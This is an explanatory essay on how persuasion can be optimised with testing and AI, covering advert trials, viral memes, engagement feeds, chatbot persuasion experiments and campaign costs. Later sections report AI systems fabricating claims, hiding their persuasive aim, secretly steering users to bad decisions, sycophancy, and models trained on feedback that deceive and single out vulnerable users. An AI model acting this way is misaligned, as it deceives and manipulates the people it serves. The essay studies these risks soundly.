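On average, the standard deviation across adverts is about half the size of the effect, so adverts are commonly 50% more or less persuasive than a typical one. Theories of persuasion were little help in predicting which adverts would work better. Research assistants coded the adverts for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and many other features, but hardly any feature predicted success consistently from one election to the next. Pushiness was the one partial exception. Pushier adverts made candidates better liked in both groups of 2020 races,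 but this did not carry over to vote choice.

Testing is therefore the best way to choose, although it is imprecise. A vote is a yes-or-no outcome with a standard deviation of up to 50 points, so telling an advert with an effect of 1.2 points from one with 1.7 would take 16 × 50² / 0.5², or 160,000 people per advert. But a campaign can benefit from a much smaller test. Suppose it tries five adverts on 2,000 people each and runs the one that scores highest. If the adverts' true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the chosen advert will on average be about 0.24 points better than one picked at random. This would increase persuasion by a fifth and cost $25,000 in surveys, plus the cost of making the extra adverts.

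Hewitt and colleagues simulated whole campaigns on the assumption that untested advertising wins one vote per $200. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing, and about 1,600 more if it split its budget optimally between testing and airtime. A campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 without testing, and about 15,200 more with the optimal split. Richer campaigns benefit more because they can afford more testing and can show the best advert to more people.

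These gains depend on the assumption that adverts that do better in a survey keep a proportionate lead on election day, when all the adverts have much smaller effects. As far as Hewitt and colleagues know, nobody has tested this. Four of the article's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, though academics from outside the company ran the analysis.

### Memes and the reproduction number

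Adverts reach people because somebody pays for the space. Memes spread from person to person without payment. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976 for any unit of culture that spreads by copying, and online it usually means a joke, picture or phrase that people pass on, often with changes. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, and the same arithmetic works for a meme:

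R = people reached by each share × chance that each of them passes it on

Suppose that everyone who shares a picture reaches 90 people, and that each of those has a 1.0% chance of sharing it in turn. Then R is 90 × 0.01 = 0.9. Each person who receives the picture leads to 0.9 further recipients on average, those lead to 0.81, and so on:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

A seed, meaning one person who receives the picture at the start, therefore leads to an average of about 10 people seeing it in all. In 99 cases out of 100 the seed does not share the picture and nobody else sees it, while in the remaining case it reaches about 900 people on average.

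If the chance of sharing is 1.2% instead, R is 1.08. Each round reaches 8% more people than the one before, on average, and the picture can keep spreading until too few people are left who haven't seen it.

Raising a share rate from 1.0% to 1.2% is an ordinary result of tuning, but here it turns a picture that dies out into one that can spread across a country. The same proportional improvement does almost nothing far below the threshold, where going from 0.20% to 0.24% raises the expected total from about 1.2 people to 1.3. A modest gain from tuning can therefore greatly increase a meme's reach without strongly affecting anyone, but only if the meme was already close to the threshold.

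### Why cascades are hard to predict

Even with R at 1.08, a picture that starts with a single share will stop spreading about 85% of the time, because the few early recipients happen not to pass it on. One of two equally good memes can therefore easily spread widely while the other does not.

Near the threshold, a small error in the estimated share rate also causes a large error in the expected total. At 1.1%, R is 0.99 and the expected total is 100 people, ten times as many as at 1.0%. Telling those two rates apart takes about 166,000 views of each version, by which time the meme has usually either spread or died. R also isn't fixed for real memes, because a post can reach 20 friends or 20 million followers depending on who shares it, a platform's ranking can change the audience at any moment, and people seldom share the same joke twice.

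In 2016, Travis Martin, Duncan Watts and colleagues tried to predict the size of cascades on Twitter from extensive data on the users, their past success and the content. Their best models explained less than half the variation. Cascades are easier to predict once they are under way. In 2014, Justin Cheng and colleagues took Facebook photos that people had already reshared five times and predicted whether the number of reshares would at least double. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the speed of the early reshares was among the best predictors. Such a forecast helps a platform choose what to promote, but it comes too late to help the person designing the meme. Salganik and colleagues saw similar randomness when they presented the same songs to different audiences.

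Image generators and language models let people tuning content make far more attempts. "One Does Not Simply Meme Alone", a 2025 study by Zhikun Wu, Thomas Weber and Florian Müller, compared memes made by people working alone, people working with a language model, and the model alone. Online raters scored the memes for humour, creativity and how likely they would be to share them. The model's own memes had the highest average scores on all three. Among the top-rated memes, however, people working alone made the funniest, and people working with the model made the most creative and shareable. A handful of memes account for most sharing, so the best ones matter more than the average. But the raters only said what they would share, and people may share different things when their friends can see.

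In 2025, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied actual sharing, using 91,452 misleading posts that users of X, formerly Twitter, had flagged with corrective notes. Posts with AI-generated content were more likely to go viral, even though they tended to come from smaller accounts. They were also more often entertaining and slightly less believable. Posts that spread widely are more likely to attract a note, so the sample misses many AI-made posts that nobody noticed. Neither study tuned memes to the responses they got.

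### Statements designed to divide

Scott Alexander's short story *Sort by Controversial* (2018) imagines content optimised for controversy instead of shares. Programmers at a start-up train a neural network on Reddit comments to predict which will cause controversy, then use it to write new ones, which they call Scissor statements. Some people find such a statement obviously true and others obviously false, and neither side can believe that the other is honestly mistaken. The programmers try one about software design on themselves and are soon fighting.

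The first step is not fiction. Reddit does let users sort posts by controversy, and its published code used to score each post roughly as

score = (upvotes + downvotes)^(smaller count / larger count)

A post with 500 upvotes and 500 downvotes scores 1,000, while one with 900 upvotes and 100 downvotes scores about 2. Anyone with enough of these votes could train a reward model on them and use it to tune a language model, as Meta did with clicks.

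However, the votes would be a poor measure of hatred, since people can split evenly over pineapple on pizza and stay friends. To find statements that wreck friendships, the optimiser would have to measure how people feel about those who disagree, which means going back to surveys. The most divisive statements might also turn out to be familiar ones about abortion or immigration, which people have been fighting over for decades.

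A Scissor statement would not quite meet the strong claim either, because it would leave each reader's opinion on the topic unchanged or make it firmer. It would damage their ability to see how a decent person could disagree. Alexander's answer to readers who think they could resist is that someone affected by such a statement doesn't feel manipulated, only certain of being right about something important. That is a real difficulty with telling people to be on their guard, but it doesn't show that such statements exist.

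### Feeds ranked by engagement and hostility

No researchers are known to have tried to build and release Scissor statements, for ethical reasons. They have instead studied feeds, which select from posts that people have already written. Feeds usually optimise for engagement, a combination of clicks, likes, replies and shares.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a list of the newest posts. The ranking showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility but may have shown them more of their own side's views. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (August 2026)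 reported similar results for X's current feed. The feed served more enraging posts to people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's feeds to test how hostile posts affect them, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025). The 1,256 American participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feeds during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to compromise. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile.

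After three days without changes, the extension reordered the feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down, which cut exposure by 91% compared with an untouched control group. In the other it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Those who saw less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but surveys inside the feed showed similar changes. Anger and sadness also shifted while participants were scrolling, but the survey after the experiment showed no measurable change in either.

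Piccardi and colleagues equate a shift of this size with about three years' change in American partisan feeling. That is a notable effect for one week, and about three quarters of participants noticed no impact on their experience of X. But it is far milder than the wrecked friendships in the story. The posts were ordinary political hostility that nobody had tuned to produce this effect, so the experiment cannot show how much stronger the effect of tuned posts would be. It also cannot show whether the effect lasts.

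Hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts in this study. An engagement-based feed may promote them anyway, because political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, and a third of the political posts were hostile. Other data suggest that hostility can itself attract engagement. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news outlets and members of Congress, in which people shared posts about the opposing side twice as often as posts about their own. Doubling the chance of sharing doubles R, although the two kinds of post may have differed in more than their subject.

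Ending engagement ranking may not be enough to undo such effects. Piccardi and colleagues note that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no evidence that showing the newest posts first changed polarisation. A newest-first feed still includes hostile posts from a user's contacts, which the browser extension targeted directly.

The extension also put short survey questions between the posts, and over the ten days participants answered about 13 on their feelings towards the other party. The high cost of measuring attitudes protects people less well from a company that owns the feed than from an outside campaign. A campaign pays $2.50 for each person it surveys, but a platform with 100 million daily users could put one such question to a tiny fraction of them and have 12,800 answers within minutes.

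## Chatbots trained on measured changes of belief

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, worked with university colleagues to have tens of thousands of people discuss politics with chatbots. They asked for people's opinions before and after, and trained a model on the answers to make it more persuasive. Opinions cost far more to collect than clicks, but they are much closer to what a persuader wants to change. The training worked, and the most persuasive chatbots used the fairly ordinary method of making a great many factual claims, some of which were false.

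### Choosing the best of twelve replies

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. The average of about 10 points that Simon reported comes from this study. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political position, for instance that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue for that position, and rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 positions, and the conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

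The first experiment also supplied the data for a reward model, a surrogate like the ones that scored music clips and Facebook adverts. The experimenters made fragments of 56,283 conversations by cutting each one off after every exchange. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how far the person's opinion would move by the end of the full conversation. To reduce overfitting, they also trained it to predict other things, such as the person's next reply and how much the person would enjoy the conversation.

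In the later experiments, the reward model worked as a filter:

1. The participant sends a message.
2. The chatbot writes at least 12 possible replies. (The preprint gives 12 for the second experiment and 20 for the third.)
3. The reward model scores each reply by its predicted effect on the person's opinion.
4. The participant sees only the reply with the highest score.

Engineers call this best-of-n sampling. Unlike the reinforcement learning that Meta used on its advert writer, it leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

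The gain depends on how much the replies differ and how well the reward model can tell them apart. On average, the highest of 12 random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain from one choice is therefore

gain = 1.63 × ρ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the replies' true effects and ρ is the correlation between the scores and those effects. If the scores are perfect, ρ is 1 and the persuader gets the full 1.63 standard deviations. If they are worthless, ρ is 0 and the persuader might as well pick a reply at random. With a ρ of 0.3, the gain is about half a standard deviation.

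The gain from picking the best reply grows slowly with the number written. The best of 1,000 replies is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, only twice as far as the best of 12.

On open models, whose weights anyone can download, this filter raised the average effect by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. That is about a third of a point for each of the seven exchanges. If ρ was 0.3 and the effects of successive replies simply add up, the formula gives a σ of roughly 0.7 points, which is how much further a reply one standard deviation better than average would move someone. The filter made a model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far larger.

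It had a much smaller effect on models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, adding 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which would mean a smaller σ. They also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but detected no gain.

This is strong evidence for the weak claim because the comparison was randomised, the untuned chatbots were already competent, and the training targeted people's stated opinions rather than clicks.

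### Personal data, size and instructions

The experiments also compared the reward model with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change to the chatbot | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, developer-trained models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to supply information | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 | 8.5 |
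| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |

Personalisation made little difference, though much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns it. Depending on the experiment, the chatbot or the reward model received the person's initial opinion, their written reasons for it, and details such as age, education and party. No way of using this information added more than a point.

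However, a questionnaire contains much less information than the record of someone's life online that Sohl-Dickstein imagined. The chatbots without personal data also learned people's views during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what personal data adds beyond what a chatbot learns by talking to someone, which may not be much when the subject is rail policy.

A model's size mattered more, but less than how its developer finished training it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be about the same size. That is more than Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not published enough about the two versions for outsiders to know which change caused the difference.

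Conversations also changed opinions more than written messages did. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more.

Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the 500 conversations that should have been most persuasive, given the model, instructions, personal data and filtering. The average effect was 15.9 points, rising to 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. That is a large change for a few minutes' typing, but on average it left these people undecided rather than converted. A fairly firm opponent, for example, would move from 25 to 51, just past the middle of the scale.

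Some of the effect lasted. One month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

### Against debaters and canvassers

The institute then tested chatbots against people who persuade competitively or professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The chatbots were leading commercial models, and in the political conversations they were instructed to argue by supplying information.

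The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the ten political topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned more if they persuaded more.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
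| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within the second experiment alone, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The coached debaters, 43 in all, spent eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what a chatbot would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

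The chatbots also won over more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. These figures count individuals, so they are better evidence about the strong claim than averages are. Slightly more than half the opponents who talked to a chatbot did not change sides, although nobody had warned them or paid them to hold out. Some of those who changed sides may have moved only a few points across the middle of the scale.

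Getting people to give away money is a harder test of persuasion than getting them to change a rating. In a separate experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, while others talked to Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with people who had chatted about something non-political, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' effect. But the stakes were low, and people may give away a pound they have just received more easily than their own savings.

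Most of these effects faded. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new choice about donating.

### More facts, faster

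The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each one. The chatbots wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether this difference explained the chatbots' lead, the experimenters limited some chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The limited chatbots did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Their conversations were longer, though, averaging 6.4 exchanges to the debaters' 4.7.

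If the chatbots' lead had come from a special phrase or tone that gets round people's judgement, it would still have fitted in a 50-word message. The limit reduced how much information the chatbots gave. Chatbots without the limit made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and those with it made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

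The 2025 experiments support the same conclusion. Chatbots told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the person's moral values or starting with sympathetic questions about their views, did worse than the simple instruction. These techniques may still work when people use them, since a chatbot's sympathy may be less convincing than a person's.

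This explanation is uncertain because limiting the length and speed of messages changed several things at once, and people who received shorter, slower messages also enjoyed the conversation less. The number of claims also explains only part of the reward model's effect. In the 2025 data, each extra claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The filter added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it gained. The rate comes from comparing different instructions and may not apply here, but the reward model was probably also picking replies that were better in some other way, such as answering the person's objection.

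The experiments also don't show that people carefully weighed all 37 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without examining the claims. The first two are close to rational persuasion. The third is a mental shortcut, and exploiting it is manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues use the term.

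The chatbots in the 2025 study also had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Susser and colleagues would count that as hidden influence even if every fact they gave was correct.

### When the facts are wrong

Many of the facts were not correct. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy was usually lower where persuasion was higher:

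- The instruction to supply information lowered the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%.
- That version was more persuasive than its August 2024 predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.
- The reward model lowered the share for open models by 2.2 points.

In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

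The false claims don't seem to have made these chatbots more persuasive. When the experimenters told one open model to invent evidence wherever that would help, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts about council tax may run out of accurate ones and make others up.

However, people are not good at telling true claims from false ones. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims had about the same association with persuasion. This weakens the reassuring interpretation that chatbots persuade by informing people. Someone may reason sensibly from a list of claims and still end up with a worse opinion than before if a third of the claims are false.

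### Voters and their candidates

Most people care more about who becomes president than about the green belt, which makes elections a harder subject for persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

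In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates, which may be why new arguments had less effect on them.

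Here too, the models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, and were far less persuasive when the experimenters stopped them from using facts. Some of their factual claims were wrong, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

The American effects are larger than the 0.8 points that Hewitt and colleagues found for an average presidential advert in 2020, but the two studies used different measures. Voters in the chatbot study had also agreed to a conversation, whereas an advert takes 30 seconds and needs no cooperation.

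### Advice with a hidden aim

In all these experiments, the chatbot argued openly for something, even if it didn't announce its goal. An assistant that people ask for advice can influence them without arguing. Tatia Lee's laboratory at the University of Hong Kong, working with Tsinghua University, tested this with 233 people and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The participants faced financial and emotional decisions with help from AI assistants, some of which were secretly designed to steer them towards poor options.

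According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, people with a biased assistant chose bad options about five to eight times more often, and the probability of a wrong decision rose by up to 38 per cent. These figures are easy to misread, because the first may refer to odds and the second to percentage points. A rise from 28% to 66%, for example, would fit both "five times" and "38 per cent". The odds would go from about 0.39 to about 1.94, but bad choices would be only a little more than twice as common.

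The effect is still large, and slightly biased advice was enough to produce it without elaborate psychological tactics. People later rated the assistant as very helpful. The experiment fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation better than any of the political conversations do, because the influence depended on people not knowing who the assistant was working for. But following an apparently knowledgeable adviser is usually sensible, and dishonest financial advisers have long exploited that habit. The experiment shows that people extend the same trust to software, but not that the software overcame a view they already held.

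### Rewarding nothing but the change of belief

Picking the best of 12 replies is mild optimisation, because the chatbot might have written any of them anyway. Reinforcement learning can change what a model writes much more. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) used it to train small open language models from the Qwen family to persuade, and measured how their honesty changed.

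The setting was the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, whose trial records run from 1674 to 1913. The model being trained played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. It had three turns to persuade a juror, who reported after each turn how likely they were to convict. The reward was the change in that number, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Because the list was fixed, fabrication was easy to define as any claim about the evidence that had no basis in the list.

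One case was the trial of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood in January 1804 during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The evidence described weeks of rumours about a phantom. The prosecutor model claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, which was not in the evidence.

Against a juror who started out doubtful, the models made about one such claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 rounds. The number of different dishonest or coercive tactics they used per trial also rose by over 25%. Fabrication also increased in two settings the models had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutritional advice.

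The juror in all these trials was another language model, so the study shows how optimisation changes a persuader but provides little evidence of how people would respond. After training, the prosecutor raised a doubtful juror's chance of convicting from 10% to an average of 96%, whatever the merits of the case. No group of people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved nearly as far.

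Some of what the prosecutors learned looks specific to persuading a language model. They became more likely to write sentences such as "I urge you to update your belief". A model may well comply, because developers train language models to follow instructions, but a person would probably find the sentence odd. The same juror model also counted the fabrications afterwards, so the exact numbers depend on its judgement.

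Some of the fabrications were mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues showed models the invented claims and asked whether the evidence supported them. The longer a model had trained, the worse it was at recognising the claims as false, so training had apparently weakened the models' ability to tell fact from invention as well as making them more willing to invent. Improving this ability did not reliably make them more honest. The best results came from a combination of telling the model which tactics were acceptable, training it briefly on honest examples, and penalising dishonest tactics in the reward.

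The penalty gives the persuader a reason not to invent claims, which the original objective did not. Honest methods such as logical argument were also linked to larger changes in the juror's belief, so a persuader did not have to lie to do well. But the original objective rewarded true and invented claims equally, and a prosecutor with only a few pieces of evidence will run out of true claims before invented ones.

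### Training on approval

Companies that run chatbots mostly don't measure their users' beliefs. They collect approval ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and chatbots can be trained on those ratings. This usually leads to sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot tends to strengthen the opinions its user already has, whereas the persuasion experiments aimed to change people's opinions.

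On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but A/B tests suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI released it.

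The A/B tests were probably right that people liked the replies, at least at first, but approval was a poor proxy for being helped.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, examines what stronger optimisation for approval might do. The researchers trained models on feedback from simulated users who wanted things such as emotional support or help with a booking. The models learned to get good ratings by deception, for instance by claiming a failed booking had gone through. One model told a simulated user recovering from addiction to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week.

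In some experiments, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this kind of behaviour. The models learned to recognise those users from what they wrote and to manipulate them, while treating almost everyone else normally. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The 0.43-point average cannot rule out this kind of personalisation either, because a very large effect on one person in 50 hardly changes an average. But the researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward manipulation, so the study can't show how many real people would.

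### Practising on simulated people

Reinforcement learning takes thousands of conversations, so simulated listeners are tempting for anyone who can't afford real ones. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) checked how closely such listeners resemble people. They had GPT-5 argue with volunteers and asked the volunteers for their opinion after every message to see when it changed.

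In 84 of these conversations, people fell into two groups of similar size. By the end, beliefs in one group had barely changed, while those in the other had changed about eleven times as much. Most of the change in the second group came early, and some of it reversed before the end. An average effect in a study like this may therefore hide many people who hardly respond. But the division could be artificial, because the statistical method will split any set of people into groups, whether or not distinct types exist.

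Ordinary language models asked to play the listener did not follow these patterns. Another language model read each transcript and the listener's changing opinions, then scored how human the listener seemed. Real people scored 80 out of 100 and the simulated listener about 65. The simulated listener was also too easy to persuade. Even a naive persuader shifted its opinion in the intended direction by 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1.

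Moore and colleagues built a better listener by giving it explicit beliefs. For the proposition that social media are making people stupid, one of the supporting beliefs might be that short videos reduce attention spans. The program updates these beliefs in three steps:

1. A language model breaks the persuader's message into separate claims.
2. Each claim raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs it concerns, and those changes carry over to the main proposition.
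3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

This listener scored 81 for human-likeness, and the naive persuader moved it slightly in the wrong direction (−0.069). The human-likeness score is another model's rating of a transcript, so it does not show that the simulation can predict how a particular person will respond.

The choice of simulated listener also changed which of several leading language models appeared to be the best persuader. This result matters more to a developer tuning a chatbot, who might have chosen a different model using the other simulation. Reinforcement learning would make the problem worse, because it searches for whatever moves the simulated listener, including weaknesses that people don't share. Even in the two-square game, the program that Dezfouli and colleagues trained did worse against people than against its surrogate.

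Anyone who wants to train a persuasion model would therefore value recorded conversations with real people, labelled with how far each one moved the person's opinion. The UK AI Security Institute has released only 24 example transcripts from the 2026 study. It withholds the rest partly to protect participants' privacy and partly to stop others using them to train persuasion models.

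## From experimental effects to effects in the world

In these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot and then asked what they thought. Outside the laboratory, a persuader has to get people's attention and keep it. Any effect has to last despite rival messages and forgetting, and it matters only if the person then acts differently. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting attention is harder, and changing a view someone already holds is harder still.

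### Multiplying the losses

A rough estimate of what remains needs three numbers:

average lasting shift = share who engage × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1% of them talk to its chatbot. Their opinions move by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of that shift remains a month later, roughly what the follow-up surveys found for GPT-4o. The average lasting shift across the million is 0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04 points, all of it from the 10,000 people who talked to the chatbot, whose opinions moved by 4 points.

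A persuader would gain most by getting more people to engage. Getting 10% of people to engage would raise the effect from 0.04 to 0.4 points. Picking replies with a reward model, which made open models about a third more persuasive, would raise it only to about 0.05. In the 2026 study, only about 15% of the chatbots' effect remained after five to ten months, which would leave 0.015 points.

The formula doesn't account for opposing campaigns or for whether a change in attitude changes behaviour. If an opponent runs an equally persuasive chatbot, much of the shift cancels out. And a voter whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will almost certainly vote as before.

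### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure both the cost of getting people's attention and the effect of the message. In two survey experiments with about 10,400 people, they compared chatbots built on Anthropic's Claude models with videos. In the first, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower "in-state" tuition fees rose by about 13 percentage points, whether people talked to the chatbot or watched a three-minute video of a teacher speaking. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. In the second, ordinary campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as the chatbot across three issues.

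These chatbots said much less than the ones that later beat champion debaters, which may explain the apparent conflict between the results. In the second experiment, the chatbot wrote a median of 281 words per conversation, slightly fewer than the chatbots in the debating study averaged per message. Its instructions also stressed listening and rapport, which had not worked well for chatbots in the 2025 study.

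Chen and colleagues then bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. Even when they offered $1 for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert wrote at least two messages. That is 0.9%, close to the 1% in the example above. Dividing the cost of each contact by its assumed lasting effect gave these prices:

| Way of reaching people | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
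|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advert without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Simon quotes the published cost per persuaded voter as $48 to $75 for chatbots, against $100 for traditional methods. The chatbots look cheaper because the calculation treats the two methods unevenly. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%, and assumes that the chatbots keep their whole effect. At 14%, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

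Someone who chooses to write to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start, so experimental effects should be discounted less for chatbots than for video adverts. Some discount is still needed because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the paid survey panel engaged more willingly than people who came through the Meta adverts.

The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result, since it means someone who has come to support a policy in a survey. In 2018, Joshua Kalla, who co-wrote the paper, and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections. Their best estimate of its persuasive effect on candidate choice was zero.

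Chatbots are also harder to scale up. The survey panel had about 110,000 active American users, so recruiting from it could yield at most 5,500 persuaded voters. If all the favourable assumptions held, showing the $1 advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters.

### What campaigns did in 2026

Several American campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the midterm elections of November 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, of which about 400 (1.7%) led to conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If each conversation had the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, they would have persuaded 20 people in total.

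Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. It said that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour. Earlier in the year, the firm had put the reply rate at 5% to 10% in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). That figure may include people who only asked it to stop. The firm sells the service, and neither report gives any measurement of changed opinions or votes.

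Chatbots may also be less persuasive by text than in the laboratory, because short messages may leave little room for the dozens of factual claims that seemed to give them their lead in the debating study. The head of Convos, another supplier, told KERA News that the era of the long political text is over. His company's bots open with a sentence and a question.

Campaigns spent far more on adverts made with AI. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) puts the total at $187 million or more. Over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advert showed Democrats in ancient Greek costume inside a Trojan horse. A Democratic strategist thought such adverts were often too absurd to work, but neither he nor the other analysts had measured their effect.

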